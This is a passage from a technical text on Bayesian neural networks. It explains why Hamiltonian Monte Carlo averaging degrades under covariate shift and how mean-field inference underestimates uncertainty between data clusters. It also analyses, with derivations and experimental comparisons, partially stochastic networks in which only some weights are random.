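The least expected result of the HMC study is in the last column of the table. On images corrupted by noise, blur and similar damage, HMC was about as accurate as a single network and clearly worse than every other model average. At the highest level of pixelation, it classified 44% of images correctly, compared with 69% for the MAP estimate, although it was more than five points better on clean images. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) explained why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same.

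Take MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the corner pixels are black, with value 0, in every training image. Let $x^i$ be such a pixel and $w_{ij}$ the weight that connects it to hidden unit $j$. The product $w_{ij}x^i$ is zero on all the training data whatever the weight is, so the likelihood does not depend on $w_{ij}$. If the prior treats this weight as independent of the others, the posterior factorises:

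$$p(W\mid D)=p(W\setminus w_{ij}\mid D)\;p(w_{ij}).$$

The weight keeps the spread it had under the prior. The MAP estimate instead sets it to the value where the prior density is highest, which is zero for the usual priors.

Now suppose a test image has noise with a standard deviation of 3 in 100 of its corner pixels, and the prior standard deviation is 0.1 (both standard deviations are settings from the MNIST experiments). Each hidden unit in a sampled network then receives an extra random input with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100}\times0.1\times3=3$. In the MAP network, the extra input is zero.

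Averaging over many samples does not cancel this disturbance, because the network is non-linear. A common hidden unit outputs $\max(0,a)$ for an input $a$. If $a=-1$, the output is 0, but after adding random inputs with a standard deviation of 3, the average output is 0.76. In Bayesian linear regression, the errors would cancel in the mean prediction. The disturbance also makes the individual networks much less accurate. When Izmailov and colleagues added noise of this size to MNIST in the earlier study, a single HMC sample had an accuracy of about 20%, compared with nearly 60% for an ordinary network.

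Black pixels are only the simplest case. Suppose that two neighbouring pixels always have the same value in training. Their contribution to a hidden unit is

$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2=\tfrac12(w_1+w_2)(x_1+x_2)+\tfrac12(w_1-w_2)(x_1-x_2),$$

and the second term is always zero. The training data say something about the sum of the weights and nothing about their difference, which keeps its prior spread if the weights have independent Gaussian priors with equal variance. Noise that makes the pixels differ then activates it. Izmailov and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed linear relation among the inputs. For convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter everywhere in an image, the relation has to hold within every patch that the filter covers.

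They tested the theory by adding noise to MNIST along particular directions. Along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least, the noise hardly affected the MAP network but greatly reduced the accuracy of the Bayesian average. Along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were similarly robust. Very small training sets cause the same problem, since 50 images can vary in at most 49 of MNIST's 784 directions. With 50 training images, the Bayesian average scored 53.4% and the MAP estimate 66.4%, but with 1,000 images their scores were level.

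The effect on calibration was milder. With a small convolutional network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian average had a better ECE and NLL than the MAP estimate on average, but was worse on both under the strongest pixelation and impulse noise. It was also much worse than a deep ensemble when the corruption was severe.

In this failure, the posterior does not concentrate at all in some directions, whereas under the misspecification described earlier it concentrates on a wrong model. If the labels came from a network with weights drawn from the prior, the corner pixels would affect them and the extra uncertainty would be justified. But nobody believes what the prior implies about corner pixels.

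Izmailov and colleagues therefore changed the prior on the first layer to a Gaussian with covariance $\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Under this prior, weights have little variance in directions where the inputs do not vary. On CIFAR-10, it was the only Bayesian variant that consistently matched deep ensembles in ECE and NLL under corruption. The prior does not help with misleading features that vary in the training inputs. When ten pixels encoded the digit in training but not in testing, it lowered the accuracy of a fully connected network from 90.8% to 87.0%.

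Some cruder methods avoid the problem because they stay close to MAP solutions. Each member of a deep ensemble has weights near zero in the unused directions, and SWAG fits its Gaussian to weights from ordinary training. These methods are therefore robust partly because they don't approximate the posterior very well. A partially Bayesian network that keeps its first layer at the MAP estimate is protected against unused inputs in the same way. A similar problem can still arise in later layers, where some hidden units may output zero on all the training data.

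### Mean-field inference between clusters of data

Mean-field variational inference treats the weights as independent. As a result, when the training data form two separate clusters, its posteriors often have too little uncertainty in the gap between them.

Consider a function with two random weights, each with a Gaussian prior of variance 1:

$$f(x)=v_1\max(0,x+1)+v_2\max(0,x).$$

The network's output $f(x)$ is always 0 at $x=-1$. Suppose we also observe $f(1)=0$ with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. Since $f(1)=2v_1+v_2$, this observation constrains the sum $2v_1+v_2$ but leaves each weight fairly uncertain. A large $v_1$ still fits the observation if $v_2$ is about $-2v_1$. Between the two points, $f(0)=v_1$ has a standard deviation of 0.45 under the exact posterior, compared with 0.10 for $f(1)$.

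A mean-field posterior cannot represent this trade-off. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ vary independently, $f(1)$ stays near 0 only if both have small variances. In the best mean-field fit, the standard deviation is 0.05 for $f(0)$ and 0.14 for $f(1)$. The uncertainty in the gap is therefore nine times too small, and smaller than the uncertainty at the data.

We can prove a general version for networks with one hidden layer of such units, if only the output weights are random. With independent output weights of variance $\sigma_j^2$ and hidden outputs $\phi_j(x)$,

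$$\mathrm{Var}\,f(x)=\sum_j\sigma_j^2\,\phi_j(x)^2.$$

Each $\phi_j^2$ is a convex function of $x$, so the variance is convex too. On a line segment between two clusters, the variance therefore cannot exceed the larger of its values at the two endpoints.

Deeper networks can escape this limit, because their later hidden units can respond most strongly in the gap, but training may not find such a solution. Sharma and colleagues fitted a network with two hidden layers to about 1,000 points in one dimension. With all the weights random, mean-field inference gave too little uncertainty in the gap, although the network could represent more (they cite Foong and colleagues, 2020, on what mean-field networks can express). This shortfall was much smaller when only the output layer was random.

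An ordinary test set will rarely reveal this, because it contains few inputs from the gaps in the training data. Mean-field inference could therefore be seriously overconfident on inputs that fall between familiar groups, despite its low ECE on CIFAR-100.

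## What holding some weights fixed changes in theory

Fixing some of a network's weights amounts to assuming that their values are known exactly, which usually reduces the uncertainty in a partially Bayesian network's predictions. We can calculate the reduction when the output is linear in the weights and the posterior is Gaussian.

### Predictive variance in the linear case

Let the output for an input be $\varphi^\top w$, where $\varphi$ is a vector of features of the input. Let the posterior over $w$ have mean $\hat w$ and precision matrix $\Lambda$, the inverse of its covariance. The output then has variance $\varphi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\varphi$. In a partial version, the weights can move only along the columns of a matrix $P$, so that $w=\hat w+Pz$. If we fix individual weights, the columns of $P$ simply pick out the others. The log posterior density along these directions is $-\tfrac12z^\top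 P^\top\Lambda Pz$ plus a constant, so $z$ has precision $P^\top\Lambda P$, and the variance of the output satisfies

$$\varphi^\top P\,(P^\top\Lambda P)^{-1}P^\top\varphi\;\le\;\varphi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\varphi.$$

For any change $v$ in the weights, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $(\varphi^\top v)^2\le(\varphi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\varphi)(v^\top\Lambda v)$, with equality when $v=\Lambda^{-1}\varphi$. The full variance is therefore the largest value of the ratio $(\varphi^\top v)^2/(v^\top\Lambda v)$, which compares how far $v$ moves the output with how strongly the posterior penalises it. The partial variance is the largest value of the same ratio among changes of the form $v=Pz$. Since these are a subset of all possible changes, the partial variance cannot exceed the full variance. Adding directions to $P$ enlarges the subset, so the partial variance either rises or stays the same.

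For example, take two weights with prior variance 1 each, and one training case with features $(1,1)$ and noise variance 1. The posterior precision is

$$\Lambda=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The table gives the variance of the output for three inputs. The last column uses a wider prior, for reasons explained below.

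| Features | Both weights random | Second weight fixed | Second weight fixed, prior variance doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| $(1,-1)$ | 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| $(2,1)$ | 2 | 2 | 8/3 |

The first input repeats the training case. The second depends on the difference between the weights. The training case gives no information about that difference, so the full model's variance for the second input is still 2, its prior value. With the second weight fixed, the variance is 1/2 for both inputs, so the partial model assigns the same uncertainty to the unfamiliar input as to the familiar one.

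The full variance is the variance that would remain if we knew the second weight, plus the variance that comes from not knowing it. Fixing the weight removes the second part. For $(1,1)$ the removed part is only 1/6, because the first weight tends to fall when the second rises, and the two changes partly cancel in the output. For $(1,-1)$ the changes add up, and the removed part is 3/2.

The calculation also applies to neural networks under the linearised Laplace approximation, which replaces the network with its first-order expansion around the MAP estimate, so that $\varphi$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The inequality then holds for every input. Raha, Khare and Patra (2026), in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, prove a version for an idealised variance averaged over inputs and extend it to binary classification. Without linearisation, the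 inequality can fail for particular fixed values, because the spread of the random weights may depend on the values at which the others are fixed.

In classification, lower variance in the logits means higher confidence. *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* (Daxberger, Nalisnick et al., 2020) uses a common approximation that divides each logit by $\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}$, where $v$ is the logit's variance. The divisor acts as a temperature that depends on the input. With two classes and a logit of 2, the confidence is 88% at zero variance, 86% at a variance of 1/2 and 82% at a variance of 2. The extra confidence is not always harmful. The HMC average was somewhat underconfident on clean CIFAR-10 images, so slightly less variance might have improved its calibration.

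### Rescaling the prior

Daxberger and colleagues compensate for the lost variance by multiplying the prior variance by the total number of weights divided by the number of random weights. Sharma and colleagues use the same factor in their HMC demonstration. The reasoning is easiest to see before any data are observed, when the output variance is the prior variance times the sum of the squared features. If a tenth of the weights are random and the features have similar sizes, about a tenth of that sum remains, and a prior variance ten times larger restores the output variance. In one of Daxberger and colleagues' image classifiers, 42,438 of 11,168,000 weights were random, which gives a factor of about 263.

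In the two-weight example the factor is 2. This restores the full variance for the training input but gives only a third of it for the unfamiliar one (last column of the table). For $(2,1)$, the partial variance exceeds the full variance, so the inequality holds only if both versions have the same prior. No factor can be right for every input, because an input whose features involve only fixed weights always has zero variance. Daxberger and colleagues note that the rule relies on a good prior for the full network. Because inference over the full network is often impossible, they recommend choosing the prior by cross-validation on the partial network.

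The inequality also assumes exact inference. Take three weights with prior variance 1 and one training case with features $(1,1,1)$ and noise variance 1. For an input with features $(1,-1,0)$, exact inference gives a variance of 2, whether it covers all three weights or only the first two. Mean-field inference over all three gives 1 because it ignores the correlations. A partial network with an accurate posterior can therefore represent more uncertainty than a full network with a crude approximation, which is Daxberger and colleagues' main argument for partial networks.

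How much variance remains depends on which weights are random. One rule is to pick the weights with the largest posterior variances, estimated with a diagonal Laplace approximation. If all weights have the same prior variance, this rule picks the weights with the smallest gradients on the training data, which barely affect the output. When Daxberger and colleagues tried it, it selected weights whose gradients were zero on every training case, so they estimated the variances with SWAG instead. Raha and colleagues prove that, for large samples and under a strong symmetry assumption on the gradients, the weights with the largest average squared gradients preserve the most variance of any subset of the same size. Under the same assumption, the diagonal Laplace rule preserves the least.

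### What a few random weights can express

A partial network may have less variance than a full one and still represent every kind of prediction. Sharma and colleagues prove that if the outcome has $n$ dimensions, a network with $n$ random biases and otherwise fixed weights can approximate essentially any continuous distribution of the outcome given the input.

The proof starts from the noise-outsourcing lemma. Any random outcome $Y$ that depends on an input $X$ can be written as

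$$Y=\tilde f(\eta,X),$$

where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise independent of $X$ and $\tilde f$ is a fixed function. For example, if a waiting time is exponentially distributed with mean $x$, we can write it as $-x\log\Phi(\eta)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, because $\Phi(\eta)$ is uniform between 0 and 1. All the randomness comes from one number whose distribution is the same for every input. The theorem assumes that some such $\tilde f$ is continuous. A wide enough network with fixed weights can then approximate it as closely as desired, for all inputs in a bounded region and all noise values up to any chosen size.

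To compute $\tilde f$, the later layers need both the noise and the input. A hidden unit with a Gaussian bias and no incoming weights supplies the noise. Other units in the same layer must pass on the input without losing information. With units that output $\max(0,a)$, two fixed units per input coordinate are enough, since $x=\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$. If the mean of the bias is high enough, the noise unit is active on all but very rare draws and passes the noise on unchanged whenever it is active.

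If every weight in a layer is random and no variance can shrink towards zero, the layer cannot pass on an exact copy of its input, and a layer of limited width may lose information that later layers need. Sharma and colleagues trained a small network in which every parameter had a standard deviation of at least 0.25. It could not match the mean of a one-dimensional data set, while a network with a single random bias could. Earlier proofs that fully random networks are expressive allow some variances to go to zero, which in effect makes those networks partially random.

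In regression, a network with random weights only in its last layer fails the theorem's condition because the noise enters after the last non-linear step. The output is linear in the random weights, so Gaussian weights produce a Gaussian distribution at every input, which cannot match the skewed distribution of waiting times. In classification, a network with fixed weights can output the class probabilities directly, and a single random draw then picks the class. An ordinary classifier with no random weights is therefore already expressive enough, so the theorem gives no reason to add them.

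Calvo-Ordoñez, Meunier and colleagues (2024), in *Partially Stochastic Infinitely Deep Bayesian Neural Networks*, extend the universality result to networks with a continuum of layers, whose weights change gradually with depth. They also prove that the architecture of some such networks prevents universality, however the noise is added. If the hidden state has the same dimension as the input, the network can stretch and bend the input space but cannot tear it, so it cannot move a disc out of a surrounding ring. A linear output layer therefore cannot give the disc one label and the ring another.

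The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them or that the trained network will be calibrated. Its random biases also have a different role from weights with a posterior. In the waiting-time example, $\eta$ represents noise in the outcome, so it must keep its full spread however many waiting times we observe, whereas a posterior over a bias that all the training cases share usually narrows as data accumulate. A network can therefore satisfy the theorem by representing aleatoric uncertainty perfectly, without representing any epistemic uncertainty.

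### Two-stage and joint training

The fixed weights have to come from somewhere, and the two usual procedures can choose different values. As before, $\Theta_S$ stands for the random weights and $\Theta_D$ for the fixed ones. Two-stage training first finds the MAP estimate of all the weights. It then keeps $\hat\Theta_D$ and computes, exactly or approximately,

$$p(\Theta_S\mid D,\hat\Theta_D)\;\propto\;p(\Theta_S)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,\Theta_S,\hat\Theta_D).$$

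The second stage can use a different prior from the one used to find the MAP estimate, which makes the rescaling above possible. The method also works on a network that someone else has already trained. In regression with a linearised Laplace approximation, the mean prediction is exactly the MAP network's prediction.

Joint training chooses $\Theta_D$ and the distribution $q$ over $\Theta_S$ together, by minimising the free energy

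$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[-\log p(D\mid\Theta_S,\Theta_D)\bigr]+\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\Theta_S)\,\|\,p(\Theta_S)\bigr),$$

usually with an added penalty on large fixed weights. If $q$ is flexible enough to match the exact posterior, this amounts to choosing the $\Theta_D$ with the highest marginal likelihood, which is the likelihood averaged over the prior on $\Theta_S$.

Suppose the fixed weights have two candidate settings, A and B. With A, settings of the random weights that hold 1% of the prior probability give the training labels a probability of 0.8. With B, settings that hold 10% give them a probability of 0.5. In both cases, the remaining settings give the labels almost no probability. If the prior densities are equal, two-stage training picks A because it contains the best single setting. Joint training picks B because its marginal likelihood is 0.05, compared with 0.008 for A. Joint training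 therefore favours fixed weights that work with a wide range of random ones.

Joint training can still overfit, since the KL term penalises only the random weights. Filippone and Linhard (2026), in *Bridging GANs and Bayesian Neural Networks via Partial Stochasticity*, make this point about generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn random noise into images or other data. They treat a GAN as a partially stochastic network whose only randomness is the input noise, and show that popular GAN training objectives substitute for the marginal likelihood. Nothing in these objectives prevents a network with enough fixed weights from assigning very high likelihood to its own training data. They recommend adding regularisation or searching for solutions where the loss is flat. In a classifier with a thousand random weights and ten million fixed ones, the KL term likewise leaves almost all the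 capacity to overfit unpenalised.

### Using the same data twice

The guarantees for exact model averaging assume that the forecaster specifies the models and the prior before seeing the data. A partial network meets this condition if its fixed weights are set without that data, for example by training on a different data set. But both procedures above usually use the same labels to set the fixed weights and to update the random ones.

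If the fixed weights are set in advance, the bound on total log loss holds, but it compares the average only with networks that share those weights. If they were fitted to the same labels, the inequality still holds algebraically, but its losses no longer come from forecasts made before the labels were known. For instance, a network whose fixed weights had memorised the training labels would have almost no loss on them but might do no better than chance on new cases.

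One way to restore the bound is to fit the fixed weights on part of the data and infer the random weights from the rest. The bound then applies to the data used for inference. Another way is to treat the posterior at the end of training as the prior for later cases and update it as each new label arrives. Including the choice of fixed weights in the bound would not help much, because averaging over just two possible values for each of a million fixed weights could add 693,000 nats to the bound, or 69 per case over 10,000 cases.

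Prior-averaged calibration fails even in the two-weight example. The average is over repeated trials, each of which draws the true weights from the prior, generates the training label and fits the model. The MAP estimate is also the posterior mean here, so its average squared error equals the full posterior variance. For features $(1,-1)$ this is 2, but with the second weight fixed at its MAP value, the model's variance is 1/2. Its 95% interval contains the true output only 67% of the time for these features, and 91% of the time for the training input. Doubling the prior variance, with the posterior still centred on the MAP estimate, raises these figures to 74% and 95%.

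Setting the second weight in advance would restore calibration only on average over problems where the true second weight has exactly that value. Similarly, the lower limit on the true model's posterior weight applies only if some network with the chosen fixed weights is true. Regardless of how the weights were fitted, Jensen's inequality still guarantees that the averaged forecast's log loss is no higher than the average log loss of its members.

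Overfitted fixed weights can also distort the posterior over the random weights, in a direction that depends on the task. In regression, people often estimate the noise variance from the training errors, which are too small when the network overfits. The data then count for too much, so the posterior is too narrow. In a Laplace approximation for two classes, each training case contributes to the posterior precision in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. This factor is 0.16 at $p=0.8$ but 0.0099 at $p=0.99$, so a network that has memorised its labels tends to get a wider posterior. Its logits are also more extreme, so its predictions could end up either more or less confident.

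### Two ways to read a partial network

Daxberger and colleagues present the partial network as an approximation to the full posterior that keeps the value of each fixed weight but sets its variance to zero. They compare removing variances, which is meant to preserve the uncertainty of the predictions, to pruning, which deletes weights while trying to preserve accuracy. On this view, a partial network is good if its predictions are close to those of the full Bayesian network. Raha and colleagues judge their methods by this criterion, but they caution that the Laplace posterior describes uncertainty only locally, around one trained solution.

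Daxberger and colleagues write the target of their approximation as the posterior of the random weights given the data, which allows for uncertainty in the other weights. Their procedure instead computes the posterior with the other weights held at their MAP values. In an appendix, they treat the two covariances as equivalent, but the covariances differ whenever the random and fixed weights are correlated. In the two-weight example, the first weight has variance 2/3 under the full posterior and 1/2 once the second is fixed.

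Sharma and colleagues see the partial network as a model in its own right, to be judged by how well it predicts. They stress that neither of their training procedures is meant to reproduce the full network's predictions. Averaging over different explanations of the data does not require every weight to vary.

The two readings conflict when the full posterior predicts badly, as it does when noise appears in pixels that were black in every training image. Fixing the first layer at its MAP estimate then makes the partial network a worse approximation to the full posterior but a better predictor. Calibration is agreement with observed frequencies, so being close to the full posterior is useful only when there is reason to trust that posterior.

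### Removing permutation symmetries

Fixing weights can also make the posterior easier to approximate. Swapping hidden units leaves a network's function unchanged, so a layer of 50 units has about $3\times10^{64}$ equivalent orderings. With the usual priors, each ordering generally corresponds to a separate posterior peak of the same shape. This doesn't affect exact averaging, because the equivalent peaks give the same predictions. But a single Gaussian can only fit one peak or spread across several, including the poor weight settings between them.

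Consider two hidden units with incoming weights $w_1$ and $w_2$:

$$f(x)=v_1\max(0,w_1x)+v_2\max(0,w_2x).$$

If all four weights are random, swapping the two units gives the same function. If we fix $v_1=1$ and $v_2=-1$, swapping $w_1$ and $w_2$ reverses the sign of the output, so the duplicate peak disappears. The duplicate remains if we fix $v_1=v_2=1$. It also remains if we fix $v_1=1$ and $v_2=2$, because doubling the input to one of these units doubles its output, so replacing $(w_1,w_2)$ by $(2w_2,\,w_1/2)$ gives the same function. When the next layer has several units, one hidden unit's outgoing weights are almost never a positive multiple of another's, so fixing that layer at its MAP estimate generally removes the duplicate peaks that come from reordering the units in the layer before it. If only the last layer is random, with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the posterior is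 exactly Gaussian, so it has a single peak.

Rochussen (2024), in *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks*, conjectures that this partly explains why the partial networks of Sharma and colleagues did well. He designed patterns of fixed weights that give every hidden unit a unique set of fixed connections. Fixing these weights at zero is simplest, but some near-symmetries can survive because a random weight close to zero acts much like a fixed zero. So he also tried fixing them at plus or minus a constant, or at their MAP values.

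He tested the patterns with mean-field inference on a small regression data set about building energy efficiency. The mean log predictive density (higher is better) was 0.684 with all weights random and 1.027 with the best pattern, which used non-zero constants. Fixing the same number of weights at randomly chosen positions gave 0.877, more than half of the improvement. Fixing weights at random positions to non-zero values also breaks many symmetries, so the comparison does not separate the effect of breaking symmetry from that of having fewer random weights. With weights fixed at MAP values, the two patterns scored 0.918 and 0.896. The lighter of the two patterns of zeros scored 0.671, slightly worse than fixing nothing.

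## Random last layers, first layers and subnetworks

According to Sharma and colleagues, the most popular partially Bayesian design has random weights only in the last layer. It is popular mostly for practical reasons. The earlier layers turn an input into a list of features, and the output is linear in the last layer's weights, so methods for linear models apply with little change. The large fixed part of the network also has to run only once per prediction.

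### A Laplace approximation for the last layer

Take a network with two classes. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the outputs of its last hidden layer for the input $x$, with a 1 added for the bias, so that the logit is $w^\top\varphi(x)$. Ordinary training gives the MAP estimate $\hat w$. One then runs the training set through the network once and computes the posterior precision

$$\Lambda=\frac1{s^2}I+\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\varphi_i\varphi_i^\top,$$

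where $s^2$ is the prior variance of each weight, and $p_i$ and $\varphi_i$ are the predicted probability and the features of training case $i$. For a new input with features $\varphi$, the logit has mean $m=\hat w^\top\varphi$ and variance $v=\varphi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\varphi$. The approximation that Daxberger and colleagues use then gives an averaged probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}},\qquad a=\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}.$$

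This requires no sampling. With 512 features, $\Lambda$ takes up about a megabyte. People usually choose the prior variance that gives the lowest NLL on held-out data.

Suppose a network has two features, and the posterior mean of each weight is 2. The training data determine the first weight well, with a posterior variance of 0.01, and the second poorly, with a variance of 2.5. Inputs with features $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ both have a mean logit of 4, but the logit variance $v$ is 0.04 for the first and 10 for the second. The network therefore assigns a probability of 0.98 to the first, the same as if $v$ were 0, and 0.86 to the second. Temperature scaling would give both the same probability.

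With two classes, a last-layer Laplace approximation divides the logit by a positive number, which changes the confidence but not the predicted class or the accuracy. With more classes, the predicted class can change if the logits have unequal variances, but the effect on accuracy is usually small.

### Confidence far from the training data

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a hidden unit that outputs $\max(0,a)$. The logit of a ReLU network is piecewise linear in the input. If we multiply an input $x$ by an ever larger number $\alpha$, the scaled input $\alpha x$ eventually stays within one linear piece, where the logit grows in proportion to $\alpha$ unless its slope is zero. As the logit grows, the confidence tends to 1, even if the input is very different from the training data.

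Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that a Gaussian posterior over the last layer keeps the confidence bounded below 1. For large $\alpha$, the features are approximately $\alpha u$ for some fixed vector $u$. The mean of the logit and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ cancels and

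$$a\;\to\;\sqrt{\frac8\pi}\;\frac{\hat w^\top u}{\sqrt{u^\top\Lambda^{-1}u}}.$$

A version of the bound that holds for every input, near or far, follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$|a|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac8\pi}\;\sqrt{\hat w^\top\Lambda\,\hat w}.$$

The second square root is the distance between $\hat w$ and zero, measured in posterior standard deviations. If there is only one feature and its weight is one standard deviation from zero, the confidence cannot exceed 0.83.

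Considering the sampled networks individually gives the same result. Far from the data, each one has a logit of very large magnitude and gives one class a probability close to 1, so the averaged probability of a class is the share of sampled networks that predict it. A few random biases are enough for the expressivity theorem, but if a ReLU classifier has no other random parameters, the slope of its logit is the same in every sample. All the sampled networks then predict the same class far from the data, and the averaged probability of that class still approaches 1.

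A confidence below 1 can still be much too high. In the example with two features, confidence approaches 0.88 as inputs move further along the second feature. Along the first feature, whose weight is 20 standard deviations from zero, the limit is only about $10^{-14}$ below 1, so the theorem still holds but makes no practical difference.

More training data weaken the bound, because the posterior standard deviations shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. With 16 times as many cases, a weight that was one standard deviation from zero will be about four standard deviations from zero, which raises the maximum confidence from 0.83 to 0.998. Even 0.83 would be far too high if the labels of distant inputs were unrelated to the network's predictions, because the calibrated confidence would then be 0.5.

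Unfamiliar images are also rarely distant in the theorem's sense, since pixel values have a fixed range. The network's uncertainty about such an image depends on the image's features. If the fixed layers give it the same features as an ordinary training image, any posterior over the last layer gives both images the same logit variance and the same predictive distribution.

### Variational last layers

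The Laplace approximation keeps the features fixed. Variational inference can instead train them together with a Gaussian posterior over the last layer, by minimising the free energy. Harrison and colleagues (2024) developed this approach, called "variational Bayesian last layers".

The free energy contains the expected log loss under the posterior, which has no closed form for a softmax classifier. Jensen's inequality gives an upper bound that needs no sampling. If the logit of class $k$ has mean $m_k$ and variance $v_k$, and $y$ is the true class, then

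$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p(y\mid x)\bigr]\;\le\;-m_y+\log\sum_k e^{\,m_k+v_k/2}.$$

This bound can be loose. Suppose there are two classes whose logits are independent with variance 1, and the mean logit is 4 for the true class and 0 for the other. The expected loss is 0.044, but the bound is 0.518. Almost all of the difference comes from the term $v/2$, where $v$ is the variance of each logit. Minimising the bound therefore favours a narrower posterior around the training features than minimising the free energy does.

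When the features and the last layer train together, the posterior can influence what the earlier layers learn. Harrison and colleagues also describe a version without this influence, which freezes the features of a trained network and fits only the posterior over the last layer.

### Selecting a subnetwork by variance

Daxberger and colleagues spread the random weights over the whole network and choose them one by one. They look for the partial posterior that is closest to the full posterior in Wasserstein distance. The squared distance is the smallest average squared movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. If the full posterior treats the weights as independent, with variances $\sigma_j^2$, then fixing weight $j$ at its mean requires an average squared movement of $\sigma_j^2$, and

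$$W_2^2=\sum_{j\ \text{fixed}}\sigma_j^2.$$

The best subnetwork of a given size therefore keeps the weights with the largest variances. Only the selection assumes independence. The next step computes a Laplace approximation with a full covariance matrix over the selected weights. For the image classifier with 42,438 random weights, this matrix has 1.8 billion entries, or about 7 gigabytes at four bytes each. A full covariance matrix over all 11 million weights would be about 69,000 times as large.

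Daxberger and colleagues reported that the method compared favourably with ensembles and with cruder posteriors over the full network. However, the Wasserstein distance measures closeness between weights, and selecting for closeness between predictions can give a different subnetwork. For example, the selection rule keeps a weight with variance 4 and gradient 0.1 and fixes one with variance 1 and gradient 1, even though the first contributes only 0.04 to the variance of the output and the second contributes 1.

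### Partial and full networks under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Sharma and colleagues compared partial and full networks under four inference methods. They ran HMC, the most accurate of the four, on three small tabular data sets about yachts, Boston house prices and the energy efficiency of buildings. The networks had two hidden layers of 50 units, or about 3,000 weights. After finding the MAP estimate, they treated the weights with the largest absolute values as random and fixed the others. They varied the number of random weights and averaged 600 samples from eight chains.

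For the standard splits, they held out a random tenth of the data for testing. For the "gap" splits, they sorted the cases by one input feature and held out the middle tenth, so the test cases fell in a region with no training data. Each result was the median over 15 splits.

On the standard splits, predictions improved as the number of random weights rose, but the gains soon levelled off. On the gap splits, predictions first improved and then got worse, so the fully random network was not the best. Izmailov and colleagues likewise found that accurate inference over all the weights can do worse than the MAP estimate on unfamiliar inputs.

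For each data set, Sharma and colleagues raised the likelihood in these posteriors to a power chosen on validation data: 6 for the yacht data, 1 for the house prices and 8 for the energy data. Each training case therefore counted several times in the yacht and energy posteriors. The results show how a tuned posterior behaves as more weights become random, which is what matters to most users, but they are weaker evidence about exact Bayesian averaging.

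### Laplace and SWAG on image classifiers

For the Laplace experiment, Sharma and colleagues used a 16-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. In one version all the layers were random, and in another only the input and output layers were. The partial version had 900 times fewer random weights and a slightly lower NLL over ten training runs, a difference statistically significant at the 5% level. Both versions used the same kind of covariance matrix, built from two small factors per layer, so the partial version's advantage can't come from a more accurate form of posterior.

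The experiment also included Daxberger and colleagues' method, which selects the weights to make random by their variance. This version estimated the variances with SWAG and used a full covariance over the selected weights. It had more random weights and a more flexible posterior, but it did worse than making the input and output layers random, a choice that requires no variance estimates.

Sharma and colleagues chose the prior variance separately for each network, using its NLL on held-out images, so each network's overall level of uncertainty could be adjusted to suit the data. This makes up for some of the variance that fixing weights removes. As a result, the comparison is mainly of how well each network distributes its uncertainty across inputs.

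Both versions made linearised predictions, in which the spread of the weights changes the variance of a logit but leaves its mean at the MAP value. This may be why a random input layer did no harm on corrupted images. In the HMC study of CIFAR-10, unconstrained first-layer weights reacted to noise and made the sampled networks misclassify images. Under linearisation, the same weights mostly lower confidence on noisy images, which is usually appropriate.

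The third method Sharma and colleagues tested was SWAG, on the same kind of classifier. Starting from trained weights, they ran it for ten more passes through the data, updating only the weights that were to be random, and averaged 30 samples. The fully random network beat the deterministic one, especially on heavily corrupted images. A network with a random input layer and first block (a group of consecutive layers) consistently beat both, and the fully random network needed 11 times as much memory for its random weights.

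Of six partial designs tested with SWAG, several had a lower NLL than the full network on clean images, but only the one with a random input layer and first block also did better under strong corruption. Random input and output layers, which worked with Laplace, did not beat the full network there.

If all seven networks were equally good, one of the six partial designs would still perform best six times in seven. With ten training runs, the winner's lead is unlikely to be pure luck, but it is probably larger than the lead a design chosen in advance would achieve.

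### Mean-field inference on CIFAR-100

For the fourth comparison, Sharma and colleagues trained a larger, 28-layer classifier with mean-field variational inference. They fitted the fixed and random weights jointly and averaged five samples per prediction. The table gives the means over three training runs.

| Random weights | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | NLL, CIFAR-100 | NLL, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
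| None | 79.3% | 0.862 | 0.187 |
| All | 77.7% | 0.944 | 0.214 |
| Input layer | 79.5% | 0.861 | 0.187 |
| Output layer | 78.9% | 0.933 | 0.189 |
| Last block and output layer | 79.0% | 0.834 | 0.168 |

Every partial network had a lower NLL than the fully random one, even though Sharma and colleagues tuned settings for the fully random network but not for the partial ones. But the fully random network is a weak baseline, because it was also worse than the deterministic network. Only the network with a random last block and output layer had a clearly lower NLL than the deterministic network on both data sets. The network with a random input layer differed from the deterministic one by 0.001 on CIFAR-100, with a standard error of 0.021.

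The version in which only the output layer is random is a simple variational last layer. On CIFAR-100, it raised the NLL from 0.862 to 0.933. This shows that making the last layer random can worsen the NLL, but the result comes from one architecture with one crude posterior, and other variational last layers may do better.

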